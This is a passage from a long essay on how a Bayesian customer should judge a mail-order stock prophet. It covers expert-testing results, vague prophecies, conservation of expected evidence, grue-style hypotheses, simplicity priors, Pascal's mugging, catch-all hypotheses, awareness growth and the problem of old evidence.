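Whitmeyer and Zhang show that the fine can work if the real expert can learn more. One of their examples has two possible outcomes, a fee of 250 and a fine of 600. A guesser expects to lose 50. A real expert who starts out equally unsure can pay 50 for information that is right three times in four, which leaves him with an average profit of 50.

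*Screening of Informed and Uninformed Experts* (Barreras and Riascos, 2019) proposes another solution, which is to make two forecasters compete. Each gets a small bonus plus the difference between his accuracy score and his rival's, so he has to pay if he does much worse. Someone who knows the true probabilities can expect at least the bonus. A guesser would lose on average to a well-informed rival, so he turns the contract down if he judges it by the worst case. This works even with a single prediction, but two guessers who agreed to give the same forecast could both collect the bonus.

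### Could she be fooled without being harmed?

In *You won't harm me if you fool me*, Echenique and Shmaya ask a question closer to the Bayesian customer's: can she avoid losing by believing a false theory, even if she can't always tell it from a true one?

In Echenique and Shmaya's model, a decision maker starts with her own theory, which gives probabilities to every possible course of events, and an expert offers her a different one. In each period she uses one of the theories to choose an action, and her payoff depends on what happens. They proved that there is a test which a true theory is certain to pass, and which a false theory passes only if adopting it would not do her substantial harm.

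Olszewski and Peski explain in *The principal-agent approach to testing experts* that the proof uses Lebesgue's decomposition theorem, a result about comparing probability distributions. The theorem lets us pick out a set of sequences that has total probability zero under the expert's theory, but may have positive probability under the customer's. The expert fails if the actual sequence is in this set, which has no chance of happening if his theory is true. Otherwise, she should expect his predictions and hers to converge, so acting on his theory will eventually be about as good, by her own estimate, as acting on hers.

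For example, suppose she thinks that each monthly change in XYZ is like a fair coin toss. If an expert says that XYZ rises in 60 percent of months, she is certain that he will fail, because she expects the long-run figure to be 50 percent. If another expert says that XYZ will rise for six months and then behave like a fair coin, she gives him a 1 in 64 chance of passing. If he passes, his forecasts will then match hers, so following them can't harm her.

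The result depends on some strong assumptions. A theory passes or fails the test only after an infinite amount of data, and the payoff comparison assumes a decision maker who becomes more and more patient, so a few years of bad advice have almost no effect on it. The calculation of harm also uses her original theory. If that theory is wrong, a false one could pass the test and do her great harm. The calculation includes only the payoffs from her actions, not any fee.

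Echenique and Shmaya also studied a society of people with different initial theories. Under some versions of the test, the society as a whole rejects most theories, including true ones, while under others it accepts true theories and rejects false ones.

In Olszewski and Peski's model, the decision maker pays the expert what he could have earned elsewhere plus a small share of her gains. After an agreed grace period, she dismisses him if her average payoff, after subtracting his pay, falls below what she would have got without him. If neither of them discounts the future, a fraud can reduce her long-run average only slightly, while a real expert gives her nearly all the benefit he could. If they do discount it, she can get close to this result only when they are very patient and she can rehire him. Oz's investors couldn't rely on such a contract, because they leave all their money in the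 fund and one crash can wipe out years of gains.

An adviser is harder to judge when nobody follows his advice. In *Testing Decision Makers without Counterfactuals*, Babichenko (2026) considers a government that makes decisions and an opposition that recommends alternatives. The public sees only the results of what the government did. If the two sides choose at the same time, a suitable scoring system can eventually identify which is better informed. If one chooses after seeing the other's choice, no scoring system can do so in every case. Competing for a good score can also lead the government to make worse decisions. Choosing at random between two options guarantees half the benefit of the best decisions, and no scoring system that identifies the better-informed side can guarantee more.

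A Bayesian has a simpler protection that doesn't require an infinite test. *Designing Experiments for External Decision Makers* (2026) explains, citing earlier work by Kamenica and Gentzkow, that someone who updates by Bayes' rule and then takes the best action by her own beliefs can't expect to be worse off for seeing more data. She loses this protection if someone shows her only part of the data and she takes it at face value. The mail-order customer keeps it, but a newspaper reader would lose it if she treated the winner's letters as though she had received them herself.

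## What if the prophecies are too vague to fail?

A seller who writes each month that XYZ is entering a testing month can keep nearly all his customers, because they rarely see a prophecy fail. The standard Bayesian reply is that they also have little reason to be impressed. If a prophecy is so vague that a guesser would be counted right 95 percent of the time, its fulfilment has a Bayes factor of only 1/0.95, or about 1.05, compared with 2 for a precise prediction at even odds.

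Here are the figures for different degrees of vagueness, if a genuine predictor never misses.

| Chance that a guess counts as fulfilled | Bayes factor from one prophecy | Bayes factor from ten |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2 | 1,024 |
| 80% | 1.25 | 9.3 |
| 95% | 1.05 | 1.7 |
| 100% | 1 | 1 |

It would take about 135 of the 95 percent prophecies to move her as much as ten sharp ones.

Vagueness doesn't raise the seller's revenue either. Suppose each customer has a prior of one in a million and would pay $10,000 for a genuine tip. After ten vague prophecies, about 60 percent of the list is still receiving letters, compared with one name in 1,024 after ten specific ones. But each remaining customer will pay only 1.7 cents instead of $10.23, so the seller still averages a cent per name on the original list. Even 1.7 cents is too high, because a customer can't work out whether to buy or sell from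 a prophecy that XYZ faces another testing month.

Yudkowsky gives a similar example in *Technical Explanation of Technical Explanation*, about the last two digits of the price of walnuts. One theory gives a 90 percent chance to 51. A vaguer one gives a 90 percent chance to the fifties as a whole, which is 9 percent for each number. If the price ends in 51, both theories were right, but the odds shift by a factor of ten towards the precise one. The vague theory can't give a 90 percent chance to every number in the fifties, because the total would be 900 percent.

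This protects the customer only if she estimates the 95 percent correctly. People often decide what a prophecy meant after they know what happened, and it can then seem much more specific than it was. Suppose she treats each "testing month" as an even-odds prediction. Ten successes multiply her odds by 1,024, so she will pay $10.23. Since 60 percent of the list will have seen all ten succeed, the seller now averages about $6 per name, roughly 600 times the earlier limit. She can guard against this by writing down, before the month begins, what would count as a miss and how likely it is. If she can't think of anything that would count as a miss, the Bayes factor is 1 and a success shouldn't change her odds.

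### Conservation of expected evidence

Vague prophecies earn little because of a more general rule, which Yudkowsky named in his essay *Conservation of Expected Evidence*. Let H be the hypothesis that the seller has foresight, and E the event that his prophecy comes true. If H is true, it is true either together with E or without it, so

P(H) = P(H and E) + P(H and not E)

The probability of H and E together is the probability of E times the probability of H given E. The same goes for "not E", so

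P(H) = P(H | E) × P(E) + P(H | not E) × P(not E)

The buyer's prior is the weighted average of her two possible posteriors, so no seller can plan a series of letters that the buyer knows is certain to convince her. If a successful prophecy would raise her confidence in the seller, a failed one must lower it, and the more certain she is that a prophecy will succeed, the less its success can raise her confidence.

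Here is how this works for a customer with a prior of 1 percent, if a genuine predictor never misses.

| Prophecy | Chance that it comes true, by her reckoning | Her belief if it does | Her belief if it doesn't |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sharp, at even odds | 50.5% | 1.98% | 0 |
| Vague, fulfilled 95% of the time anyway | 95.05% | 1.05% | 0 |
| Certain to count as fulfilled | 100% | 1% | Cannot happen |

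Yudkowsky illustrates the rule with Friedrich Spee, a priest who heard the confessions of condemned witches and attacked the trials in a 1631 book. The courts took a bad life as proof of guilt, but they also took a good life as proof, on the grounds that witches try to appear virtuous. They treated both fear and calm in prison as signs of guilt. Spee had seen enough cases to notice that the courts reached the same verdict either way, but anyone following a single trial would have heard only one version of the argument.

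The seller's customer is in a similar position, because each month she sees either a rise or a fall. If either one would make her more confident in the seller, she should have been more confident before the month began.

### A belief that evidence can't touch

If a prophecy can't fail, it can't count against the seller. Suppose he does see the future, but so dimly that he can only write that a month will be testing. His letters are then just as likely to come true as they would be if he saw nothing, so each has a Bayes factor of 1. If the recipient starts out thinking this hypothesis is 30 percent likely, she will still think so after a thousand letters.

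Popper would have called such a hypothesis unscientific because no observation could refute it. Yudkowsky argues that probability theory explains what is right about Popper's demand for bold theories, because a theory that makes riskier predictions gains more probability when they come true. But under Bayes' rule, a vague theory still keeps its prior probability unless a more precise rival makes correct predictions.

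Vagueness does little harm in the case of dim foresight about XYZ, because the buyer can't trade on it. It matters much more when she has to act on an untestable belief.

### Right until you pay

Elliot Temple argued on Less Wrong in April 2011 that precise theories have the same problem. His *reply to benelliott about Popper issues* answered a member who had said that seeing a white swan supports the theory that all swans are white. Temple objected that it equally supports infinitely many other theories that predicted the same experience, such as that all swans are black and the observer was hallucinating. If a Bayesian brings in something else to tell them apart, Temple wrote, "The new thing does all the work."

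He also complained that the Bayesian idea of support discourages cautious predictions, because a theory gains the most support when it makes every prediction with 100 percent confidence.

Both complaints apply to the letters. One hypothesis is that the seller is always right, and another is that he is right until she pays and wrong afterwards. The six free successes were certain under either hypothesis, so they raise the odds of each against guessing by a factor of 64 and leave the odds between the two unchanged. But the hypotheses differ on the seventh prediction, the only one she would be paying for. More free letters wouldn't help, because none of them tests what happens after payment.

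If she thinks the two hypotheses equally likely, the tip is worthless. (If she were sure of the second, it would be as valuable as a real prophet's, since she could bet the other way. Yudkowsky makes the same point about anyone who is reliably wrong.)

The philosopher Nelson Goodman made this kind of hypothesis famous in *Fact, Fiction, and Forecast* (1955) with the word "grue". A thing is grue if someone examines it before a certain future date and it is green, or if nobody does and it is blue. Every emerald examined so far is both green and grue, so the record fits "all emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are grue" equally well, but they predict different colors for emeralds dug up after that date. In the letters, the switch comes at payment instead of on a set date.

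Yudkowsky uses a coin to give a good answer to Temple's complaint about 100 percent confidence. Suppose you think there is a 1 percent chance that someone has rigged a coin to produce one particular sequence of ten tosses. You toss it ten times. The hypothesis that it was rigged for the sequence you got made that result certain, so its odds against a fair coin rise by a factor of 1,024. But your 1 percent was spread across 1,024 possible sequences, so this hypothesis started at about a thousandth of 1 percent and ends at about 1 percent. You have learned which sequence the coin would be rigged for, but the probability that it is rigged is still 1 percent.

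Anyone who waits for the result and then picks the theory that predicted it with certainty is repeating the mail-order scheme, with theories in place of customers. Yudkowsky says he would suspect the coin if someone had written down the sequence beforehand in a sealed envelope, provided "that she only sealed one envelope, and not a million." If the same ten-toss sequence came up a second time, that would also raise the odds of rigging, to about ten to one.

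This doesn't dispose of "right until you pay", because a customer could think of that before the first letter arrived.

### Does simplicity settle it?

Many Bayesians reply that simpler hypotheses deserve higher priors. The mathematician Ray Solomonoff made this precise by treating each hypothesis as a computer program. Every extra bit in the shortest program for a hypothesis halves its prior. "Right until you pay, wrong afterwards" needs an extra clause about payment. If that clause takes 20 bits, the hypothesis starts out about a million times less probable than "always right" and stays that way.

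Priors like this also deal with the infinite number of rivals. Suppose half the prior goes to "always right". The hypothesis that the seller's first mistake comes in letter 1 gets a quarter, the one for letter 2 gets an eighth, the one for letter 3 a sixteenth, and so on. After six correct letters, infinitely many of these rivals survive, but together they are only 1/64 as probable as "always right". Temple was correct that the evidence doesn't change the order of the surviving hypotheses, but it does shrink the rivals' combined share.

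However, Goodman's example also shows that simplicity depends on the language. We could call a prediction "payright" if it is right and comes before payment, or wrong and comes after. "All his predictions are payright" is then as short as "all his predictions are right". Someone who grew up with this word would need an extra clause to describe an honest prophet, whose predictions are payright only until you pay. Programming languages also differ in which hypotheses they can express briefly. Switching between two languages changes the length of the shortest program by at most a fixed number of bits, which hardly matters with enough data. But six even-odds predictions provide only six bits, and none of them is evidence about what happens after payment.

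No program can calculate Solomonoff's prior exactly, which is also a practical difficulty. One commenter on Temple's post doubted that anyone could even approximate it, and another replied that ordinary file-compression software already gives useful estimates of complexity. The lack of an exact calculation is a serious problem for anyone who wants to build a perfect reasoner, but the customer only needs a rough comparison between two hypotheses.

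She should be careful about which hypothesis she calls simple. A seller who posts his letters after the event, under a false postmark, will be right for as long as she only reads them. Once she needs the prediction early enough to trade on it, he will have to guess. This version of "right until you pay" takes longer to describe in English than "he can see the future", but it is far more plausible. A defender of simplicity can answer that length in English is a poor measure of it. In *Pascal's Muggle* (2013), Yudkowsky points out that Thor sounds like a simpler explanation of lightning than the equations of electromagnetism, but a program that simulated Thor's mind would be much longer than one that solved the equations. Foresight may be just as complicated once someone has to spell out how it works.

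Temple was therefore right that only the prior can decide between hypotheses that fit the record equally well. His own method needs something similar to a prior. Following the physicist David Deutsch, he objects to arbitrary changes that ruin a theory's explanation. In the Greek myth, winter comes because Demeter is grieving for her daughter Persephone. A believer who learns that the southern hemisphere has summer at the same time can say that Demeter only chills the region around her. The theory that the Earth's tilt causes the seasons is harder to patch.

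By this standard, the customer should reject the hypothesis "right until you pay" if it comes with no reason why payment would matter, but take it seriously if it comes with a false postmark. A sensible prior gives the same result. One of Temple's critics wrote that Bayesianism puts all the unavoidable ambiguity into the prior, while Popper's philosophy spreads it through the definitions.

### When the promise grows faster than the doubt

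The prior matters even more if the seller makes a promise instead of predictions. Earlier, his takings were limited to her prior multiplied by the value of a genuine tip, or one cent per name for a $10,000 tip. If he can promise whatever he likes, that limit holds only if her doubt grows enough with the size of the promise. The table shows the most she would pay before seeing any evidence.

| How her probability falls as the promise grows | $10,000 | $1 million | $1 trillion |
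|---|---|---|---|
| With the square of the promise | 1 cent | 0.01 cents | Almost nothing |
| In proportion to the promise | 1 cent | 1 cent | 1 cent |
| With the square root of the promise | 1 cent | 10 cents | $100 |
| Not at all | 1 cent | $1 | $1 million |

In the last two rows, the seller can get any sum she is able to pay by promising enough.

Yudkowsky called this problem Pascal's mugging, after Blaise Pascal's argument that even a small chance of eternal life makes it worth believing in God. In *Pascal's Mugging* (2007), a stranger demands five dollars and threatens to use magic powers to simulate and kill an unimaginable number of people unless he gets it. A prior based on simplicity doesn't help much, because some enormous numbers are easy to describe. A googol is a 1 followed by a hundred zeros, and a googolplex is a 1 followed by a googol zeros. If the stranger's story takes 1,000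 bits to specify, its prior is about 1 in 10³⁰¹. Multiplying a googolplex by that prior removes only 301 of its googol zeros.

*Pascal's mugging* (Bostrom 2009) turns the problem into a dialogue. A mugger who has forgotten his gun asks Pascal for his wallet, which contains 10 livres, and promises to return tomorrow with more money. Pascal gives him perhaps one chance in 1,000 of returning with 100 livres. When the mugger offers 2,000 times the contents of the wallet, Pascal sensibly replies that this is much less likely.

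The mugger then claims to have magic powers, and asks how likely it is that he would use them to keep any promise, however extravagant. Pascal says one in 10 quadrillion. The wallet is worth one happy day to Pascal, so the mugger offers him 1,000 quadrillion happy days. Pascal can expect 100 happy days in exchange for one, and he hands over the wallet. His mistake, if it was one, was to name a single probability before he knew the size of the promise, which is the case in the last row of the table.

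Yudkowsky thinks Bostrom's numbers are too small to show the real difficulty, since he would give a random stranger less than one chance in 10¹⁸ of having such powers. In his version, the problem arises even without a mugger. If possible payoffs grow faster than their probabilities shrink, the sum that defines expected utility does not converge, so an agent trying to maximise it can't compare any two actions.

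Yudkowsky rejects the objection that the stranger is just as likely to do the opposite of what he promises, so that the possibilities cancel out. He replies that they would have to cancel almost perfectly. With a googolplex lives at stake, the slightest difference between the two probabilities would determine the better choice, and the stranger's words are at least slight evidence of what he will do.

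### What does it cost to say no?

She could instead hold that there is a limit to how good or bad any outcome can be. This assumption, called bounded utility, fully restores the earlier protection. If nothing could be worth more than $10 million to her and her prior is one in a million, the seller can take at most $10 per name, whatever he promises.

The drawback is that she must eventually turn down some very attractive trades. Nick Beckstead and Teruji Thomas discuss this problem in "A Paradox for Tiny Probabilities and Enormous Values". Suppose she is certain to get a good outcome, and someone offers to make it vastly better in exchange for cutting its probability by 1 percent. That seems worth accepting, and so does the next such offer. But if she accepts 1,375 of them, her chance of getting anything falls below one in a million. To avoid this, she has to refuse one of the trades, however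 much better the outcome would become, or else accept that her preferences are circular.

But a seller can also exploit a customer with unbounded utility. Suppose a ticket pays 2 happy days if a coin first lands tails on the first toss, 4 if it first lands tails on the second, 8 on the third, and so on. Each possibility adds one day to the expected value, so the total is infinite. A customer who maximises expected happy days would swap whatever prize they won for a new ticket.

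The seller offers her a choice between this ticket and a second one that pays a day more on the same coin. If she takes the second, he will let her exchange her prize for a new ticket that pays a day less than the first kind. She knows that she would always make the exchange, so she takes the first ticket. If she had taken the second and kept her prize, she would have been a day better off however the coin landed. She followed Bayes' rule throughout, and lost because there was no limit to how much she could value an outcome.

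The economist Robin Hanson proposed changing the probabilities instead. In a comment under Yudkowsky's 2007 essay, he argued that if one person controls the fate of *N* others, few people can be in that position, so your prior probability of being that person should be roughly 1 in *N*. This is now called a leverage penalty, and it puts the customer in the second row of the table, where the seller gains nothing by promising more.

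*Pascal's Muggle* describes two problems with the penalty. Suppose the stranger opens a hole in the sky and repeats his offer to save a googolplex lives. Someone who applies the penalty must still be almost certain that he is lying, because no evidence a human brain could take in would overcome odds of a googolplex to one. She would also have to reject a simple physical theory that fitted every observation if it implied that our descendants could number a googolplex.

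Yudkowsky found that this does less damage to her actions than to her beliefs. If the hole in the sky is a billion times more likely if the stranger's story is true than if it is false, the expected number of lives she would save rises to about a billion, and she pays the five dollars. The amount she would pay depends on the evidence, not the size of the promise. He was still uneasy about someone handing over money while feeling sure it would do no good, but he had no better proposal. He also thought the penalty had to be combined with one for complexity, because otherwise the sum of all the possible payoffs still wouldn't converge.

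*What is so wrong with the dogmatic solution to recklessness* argues that the most promising reason for refusing a mugger is a prior that penalises large payoffs, but concedes that such priors would still permit some long-shot gambles.

A third approach is to ignore tiny probabilities. Nicolaus Bernoulli suggested this in 1714, and the philosopher Bradley Monton defended it in 2019. But people can divide a risk as finely as they like. If a drug has a one in 10,000 chance of killing you, but could do so in a thousand equally likely ways, each way has only a one in ten million chance. Someone who ignores anything below one in a million might then ignore the danger completely.

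Ignoring small probabilities is also a weak defence against a mail-order prophet, because he can manufacture evidence. Suppose the customer ignores any probability below one in 10,000, and thinks there is a one-in-a-million chance that the seller has both foresight and the power to keep an enormous promise. At first she pays nothing. After seven correct predictions, her probability rises to about 1.3 in 10,000, so she can no longer ignore the promise. The seller needs only 128 names and about $208 in stamps to guarantee that somebody receives seven correct predictions. If her utility is unbounded and the size of the promise doesn't make her more doubtful, he can then ask for everything she owns.

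Some philosophers think it is better to accept the gambles. Fanaticism, in this debate, is the view that any chance, however tiny, of a good enough outcome is better than a guaranteed modest benefit. Wilkinson's *In defence of fanaticism* (2022) argues that rejecting this view has worse consequences than accepting it. For example, someone who rejects it might have to choose between two charities based on what happened in ancient Egypt, which neither charity could affect. She might also not rank two options the way she already knows she would if she learned more.

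Tarsney (2023), in *Against Anti-Fanaticism*, agrees that the intuitions against fanaticism are untenable in their full generality. But according to an online *Summary* of the paper, he does not endorse fanaticism, and thinks sceptics should look for a middle ground. Tarsney (2026), in *Small Probabilities and High Stakes*, defends one, on which rationality permits a range of attitudes to extreme risks and rules out only the most sweeping forms of fanaticism and its opposite. He argues that in realistic circumstances people must still very often go by expected value, even when the probabilities seem small, but have some freedom in sufficiently extreme cases. A stranger's letter offering a googolplex of happy lives is surely extreme enough for the customer to throw it away rationally, though a neighbour who sent the stranger five dollars might be no less rational.

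## What if the customer has never thought of the trick?

A customer who throws away a stranger's letter is relying on what she already knows, for example that strangers who offer easy money are usually trying to get hers. Max Kaye, the critic who posted the question on Less Wrong, thought most of the replies depended on this kind of knowledge. He accepted that Bayesians with sensible priors would not fall for the scheme, but argued that people start out with bad priors and don't know what they have failed to consider. If a Bayesian is safe only once she has learned about fraud, her safety seems to come from that knowledge and not from Bayes' rule.

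Kaye was more interested in science than in swindles. In new areas of research, nobody has enough experience to say which explanations are likely, and the true one may be one that nobody has thought of.

Not knowing about the mail-order scheme does a customer little harm. She will think the seller is a lucky guesser, and her belief in foresight will be about the same as if she had suspected the trick, because halving a list is no more likely than guessing to give her a perfect run.

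Her ignorance matters more if she has no grounds for a low prior. A sheltered child who starts out thinking foresight as likely as luck will be 98 percent sure of the seller's foresight after six correct letters. Her ignorance also matters if the seller uses a trick she hasn't thought of that works much more often than luck, such as posting his letters late under a false postmark. If luck is the only other explanation she can think of, even the customer with a prior of one in a million will be 51 percent sure that he has foresight after twenty such letters.

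### A Bayesian in 1901

Kaye's example was a Bayesian astronomer in 1901. Almost every measurement of the planets agreed with Newton's law of gravity. The main exception was Mercury, whose orbit shifted slightly faster than the law predicted. It was reasonable to guess that an undiscovered planet was pulling on Mercury, since astronomers had found Neptune by using Newton's law to work out where it must be. The correct explanation was general relativity, which Albert Einstein did not complete until 1915.

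Suppose the astronomer gives 90 percent to Newton's law with no further planet, 9 percent to Newton's law with an undiscovered planet, and 1 percent to something else. If Newton was right and there is no further planet, the measurements of Mercury must be mistaken, and she gives that a chance of 1 in 100,000. She thinks an undiscovered planet would have a 1 in 10 chance of producing the motion that astronomers saw, and "something else" a 1 in 100 chance. By Bayes' rule, she should then be about 99 percent sure that there is an undiscovered planet, although there isn't one.

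In Kaye's comparison, general relativity corresponds to the scam. The astronomer reasons correctly from the explanations she has, but becomes confident in a false one because she hasn't thought of the true one.

### A reserve for the unknown

She did set aside 1 percent for something else. The philosopher Abner Shimony called this the catch-all hypothesis, the possibility that the truth is something nobody has thought of yet. Salmon explains in *Rationality and Objectivity in Science* that Shimony wanted scientists to give it a fairly high prior, because experience has taught them that science is difficult and that their first ideas are often wrong.

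The philosopher Kyle Stanford has collected evidence that the reserve should be large. He argues that scientists have repeatedly settled on the best theory they could think of and missed a better one. Charles Darwin, for example, explained heredity by supposing that parents' features somehow cause the same features in their children. He did not consider that both might have a common cause, which later biologists identified as genetic material. Stanford calls the missed theories unconceived alternatives, and expects that today's scientists are missing some too.

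Bayes' rule requires a likelihood for the catch-all as well as a prior. Suppose the astronomer's colleagues search for the new planet, with a 99 percent chance of finding it if it is there, and find nothing. Her belief in "something else" then depends on the likelihood she gives it, as shown below.

| Chance of Mercury's motion if the truth is something else | Belief in something else after Mercury | After the search fails |
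|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.01% | 1% |
| 1 in 100 | 1.1% | 50% |
| Certain | 53% | 99% |

In the second row the reserve works as intended, since the failed search leaves her thinking that an unknown theory is as likely as not. But it is hard to see how anyone in 1901 could have chosen between the rows. General relativity fits Mercury's motion, but "something else" also includes countless theories that do not, and she can't average over theories she has never imagined. Salmon calls the likelihood of the evidence under "something else" "totally intractable", because estimating it would mean guessing the future history of science.

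Statisticians argued about this at a meeting whose discussion was published in 1962. In the excerpt in Error Statistics' *G.A. Barnard* (2014), Leonard Savage suggests adding a "something else" hypothesis but admits that its likelihood is vague. In Error Statistics' *G.A. Barnard* (2017), Dennis Lindley says he could reserve a small probability, ε, for other hypotheses and apply his calculations to the rest. George Barnard replies that posteriors from two such experiments could not then be compared, since each would depend on an unspecified reserve.

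Salmon avoids the catch-all by comparing only the theories that scientists have proposed. The ratio of two theories' posteriors depends only on their own priors and likelihoods. This may be enough for a scientist choosing which theory to work on, but not for a customer deciding what to pay. She can work out that foresight is slightly more probable than luck after twenty letters, but if she doesn't know how much probability to leave for other explanations, a $10,000 tip might be worth $5,000 to her or $50.

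### Can she estimate what she hasn't imagined?

The customer is better placed than the astronomer studying Mercury, because a swindler chooses his trick to produce an impressive record. Someone who has watched ten conjurers without working out their tricks will have no idea how the eleventh does his act, but she has good reason to think that he uses a trick and that it will probably work.

The ceiling on the customer's belief in foresight depends on the prior for unlisted tricks multiplied by the chance that they produce the run. She only needs to estimate this product, not either number separately. She could base her estimate on how often something that amazed her turned out to have an ordinary explanation she had missed.

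Some economists have modelled this kind of foresight about one's own ignorance. Karni and Vierø (2014) describe people who expect to discover things they cannot yet imagine, and who take this into account when making decisions. Simon Grant and John Quiggin base the probability of a catch-all on how often a person has been surprised before.

This doesn't fully answer Kaye, since a child who has never been caught out has no such record to use. He also asked about unknowns that would benefit you, such as a bank error in your favour. The customer's reserve includes honest surprises as well as tricks, because the seller might have a source inside the company or a forecasting method she has never heard of. If she splits her reserve evenly between unlisted tricks and unlisted ways of really knowing, and both produce long runs of correct tips equally often, then a long run will leave her about 50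 percent sure that the seller's next tip is good. The reserve protects her only if she thinks that most of what she doesn't know about strangers' offers is unfavourable to her.

A customer can also be too suspicious. Shimony, in *Vindication*, warns that scepticism will stop people from learning anything if they let possible but unspecified biases undermine every test. He advises naming a particular source of bias and checking for it. The customer might not be able to rule out every trick, but she could ask a friend to collect the next letter from the seller in person, before the month begins.

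### When she hears about the trick

Suppose the customer has received twenty correct letters and is 51 percent sure that the seller has foresight. A friend then tells her that some sellers fake their postmarks. What should she believe now?

Bayes' rule tells the customer how to redistribute her probability when she learns that something she had considered is true, but she had given no probability to a false postmark, so the rule alone does not tell her how to respond. Philosophers call becoming aware of a new possibility "awareness growth". The economists Karni and Vierø (2013), in *Reverse Bayesianism*, proposed that people should make room for the new possibility without changing the ratios between the probabilities of the old ones.

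In the letters example, foresight is 1.05 times as probable as luck, so that ratio has to stay the same. The table shows several ways to keep it.

| Probability she gives the trick | Foresight | Luck |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 51.1% | 48.8% |
| 50% | 25.6% | 24.4% |
| 98.1% | 0.98% | 0.94% |

The rule permits all three rows. It tells her how to shrink her old beliefs, but not how much.

One in a thousand seems a sensible probability for a trick of this kind before the letters prove correct. The first row uses that figure for the probability afterwards, and so leaves out the evidence from the letters. A trick that works one time in ten is about 105,000 times as likely as luck to produce twenty successes. If the customer goes back to the beginning, gives the trick a prior of one in a thousand, and applies Bayes' rule to the letters again, she gets the last row. Her belief in foresight falls to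 about 1 percent, though she has received no new letters.

### Using old evidence twice

Going back to the beginning raises a problem that the philosopher Clark Glymour described in 1980. If someone already knows a fact, its probability for her is 1, so updating on it can't change her other probabilities. Physicists regard Mercury's motion as some of the best evidence Einstein had for general relativity. But astronomers knew about that motion long before they heard of the theory, so by a strict reading of Bayes' rule it could not have been evidence for it. The customer's twenty letters are also old evidence, because she has already read them by the time she thinks of the trick.

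One solution is for the customer to imagine that she doesn't yet know whether the letters were correct. She then asks how probable she would have thought the trick, and how probable the trick would make correct letters. Daniel Garber suggested instead that people in such cases learn a new connection, such as that general relativity explains Mercury's orbit. This describes the customer well, since she discovers that a false postmark would explain her letters. But the trick still has to be among her hypotheses before she can connect it to anything.

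The philosophers Sylvia Wenmackers and Jan-Willem Romeijn combine the two steps. In their example, a food inspector tests five dishes for salmonella. She assumes that each dish has a 1 percent chance of infection in a careful kitchen and a 20 percent chance in a careless one. All five tests are positive. This result has a probability of 1 in 10 billion in a careful kitchen and 1 in 3,125 in a careless one, so she would ordinarily be almost sure that the kitchen was careless. Then she realises that her test strips may be contaminated, in which case all five tests would be positive whatever she tested. She goes back to her prior probabilities, gives contamination the same prior as each of the other two hypotheses, and finds that it is now 3,125 times as probable as a careless kitchen.

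The inspector had a warning that she might need another explanation, because even her better one made the result very surprising. The physicist David Brewster had a similar warning in the nineteenth century, when he found that some gases block light of very precise colours. Salmon points out that neither the wave theory nor the particle theory of light could explain this, and that with hindsight the catch-all was looking very strong. The customer gets no such warning from her letters, because they were all certain to be right if the seller has foresight.

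### Where does the room come from?

If the customer had set aside some probability for explanations she hadn't thought of, she could give part of it to the trick when she learns of it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a newly discovered disease. Doctors who had allowed for "some unknown disease" can now name one of the possibilities, and the catch-all covers only the diseases that are still unknown.

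The philosopher John Earman worried that this would eventually leave too little probability for new theories. If each one took half of what was left, the tenth would get less than a thousandth of the original reserve. Wenmackers and Romeijn avoid the problem by never saying how large the reserve is, so all their probabilities are conditional. The inspector can say how likely contamination is assuming one of her three explanations is true, but not how likely it is outright.

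Steele and Stefánsson raise a more basic objection to catch-alls in *Belief Revision for Growing Awareness*. To know what "everything else" covers, people would seem to need to grasp all the possibilities, including the ones they can't describe. Steele and Stefánsson admit that people can have opinions about vague propositions, but doubt that rationality requires everyone to have an opinion about the catch-all.

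They also reject reverse Bayesianism as a general rule, because a new idea can change the relative probabilities of the old ones. In one of their examples, you see your partner enter your best friend's house on an evening when she had said she would be working late. You conclude that the two are having an affair rather than being just good friends. Then someone suggests that they might be planning a surprise party for your birthday. This makes an affair less probable relative to friendship, even though you had already thought of both.

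A defender of the rule could say that you first made room for the party, keeping the old ratios, and then revised them. Steele and Stefánsson think the second step is artificial, since you learned nothing between the two. Roussos (2024), in *Awareness revision and belief extension*, proposes two different stages, in which people first work out how the new possibility fits with the old ones and only then decide how probable everything is. He argues that Anna Mahtani's counterexamples show that the first stage needs its own theory.

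The customer's old ratio could change in the same way. Hearing about false postmarks might remind her that people who write to strangers usually want money, which counts against foresight more than against luck. She would then have reason to lower her prior for foresight as well as add the trick. Starting again from the beginning lets her do both, but it also lets her cheat by inventing a trick after reaching a conclusion she dislikes and giving it whatever prior avoids that conclusion. Wenmackers and Romeijn suggest using known frequencies where there are any, such as how often test strips are contaminated or how often sellers deceive their customers.

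### What if she had thought of everything?

All these difficulties arise because someone thinks of a hypothesis late. An ideal reasoner would have every hypothesis from the start. Solomonoff's prior is the closest anyone has come to this, because it gives some probability to every pattern that a computer program could produce. In 1901 such a reasoner would already have been considering general relativity, years before Einstein proposed it. It would also have no problem of old evidence, since no hypothesis would be new to it.

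The reasoner also has a guarantee that assumes only that some program can produce the pattern. Suppose the shortest program that correctly predicts every rise and fall of XYZ takes 100 bits, so that its prior is 1 in 2¹⁰⁰. The reasoner's probability for the whole sequence can never fall below that. Each time the reasoner gives the actual outcome a probability of one half or less, its probability for the whole sequence at least halves. This can therefore happen at most 100 times, however long the sequence is.

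No computer can run this method, and no method that a computer can run has such a guarantee. For any program that predicts whether XYZ will rise or fall, a second program can run the first and output the opposite of whichever outcome the first gives the higher probability. If XYZ follows the second program's output, the first program will be wrong every month, even though the pattern is computable. Hilary Putnam made a related argument in 1963 against Rudolf Carnap's attempt to build a logic of induction.

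Kaye complained, correctly, that people who are not ideal reasoners need a source of new ideas, and that Bayes' rule does not supply them. A perfect chess player would consider every possible continuation, but telling this to a beginner won't help her find a good move. Fitelson and Thomason (2008) add in *Bayesians sometimes cannot ignore* that leaving out implausible hypotheses is not always safe. The false-postmark hypothesis shows why, since its probability rises from one in a thousand to 98 percent.

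The ideal is still useful once someone has thought of the missing hypothesis. The customer can then calculate what she would believe now if the trick had been on her list all along. That calculation took her from 51 percent to 1 percent, and it determines how much probability to give the trick, which reverse Bayesianism does not. But she can't do it until her friend mentions the postmarks.

### Trusting him a little at a time

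Another kind of protection does not require the customer to imagine the trick or to have a prior for the seller's honesty. It comes from meta-induction, a theory that the philosopher Gerhard Schurz developed from an idea of Hans Reichenbach's. Reichenbach was trying to answer Hume's question of why the past should be any guide to the future. He suggested that a method of prediction might be justified because it does as well as any alternative, even if nobody can prove that it will succeed.

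Meta-induction applies this to the choice between methods. You predict events by keeping track of how well each available method has done and giving more weight to the successful ones. *Epistemic Engineering* (Feldbacher-Escamilla 2019) explains a result from machine learning that guarantees this approach will do well in the long run compared with all the available methods, whatever happens.

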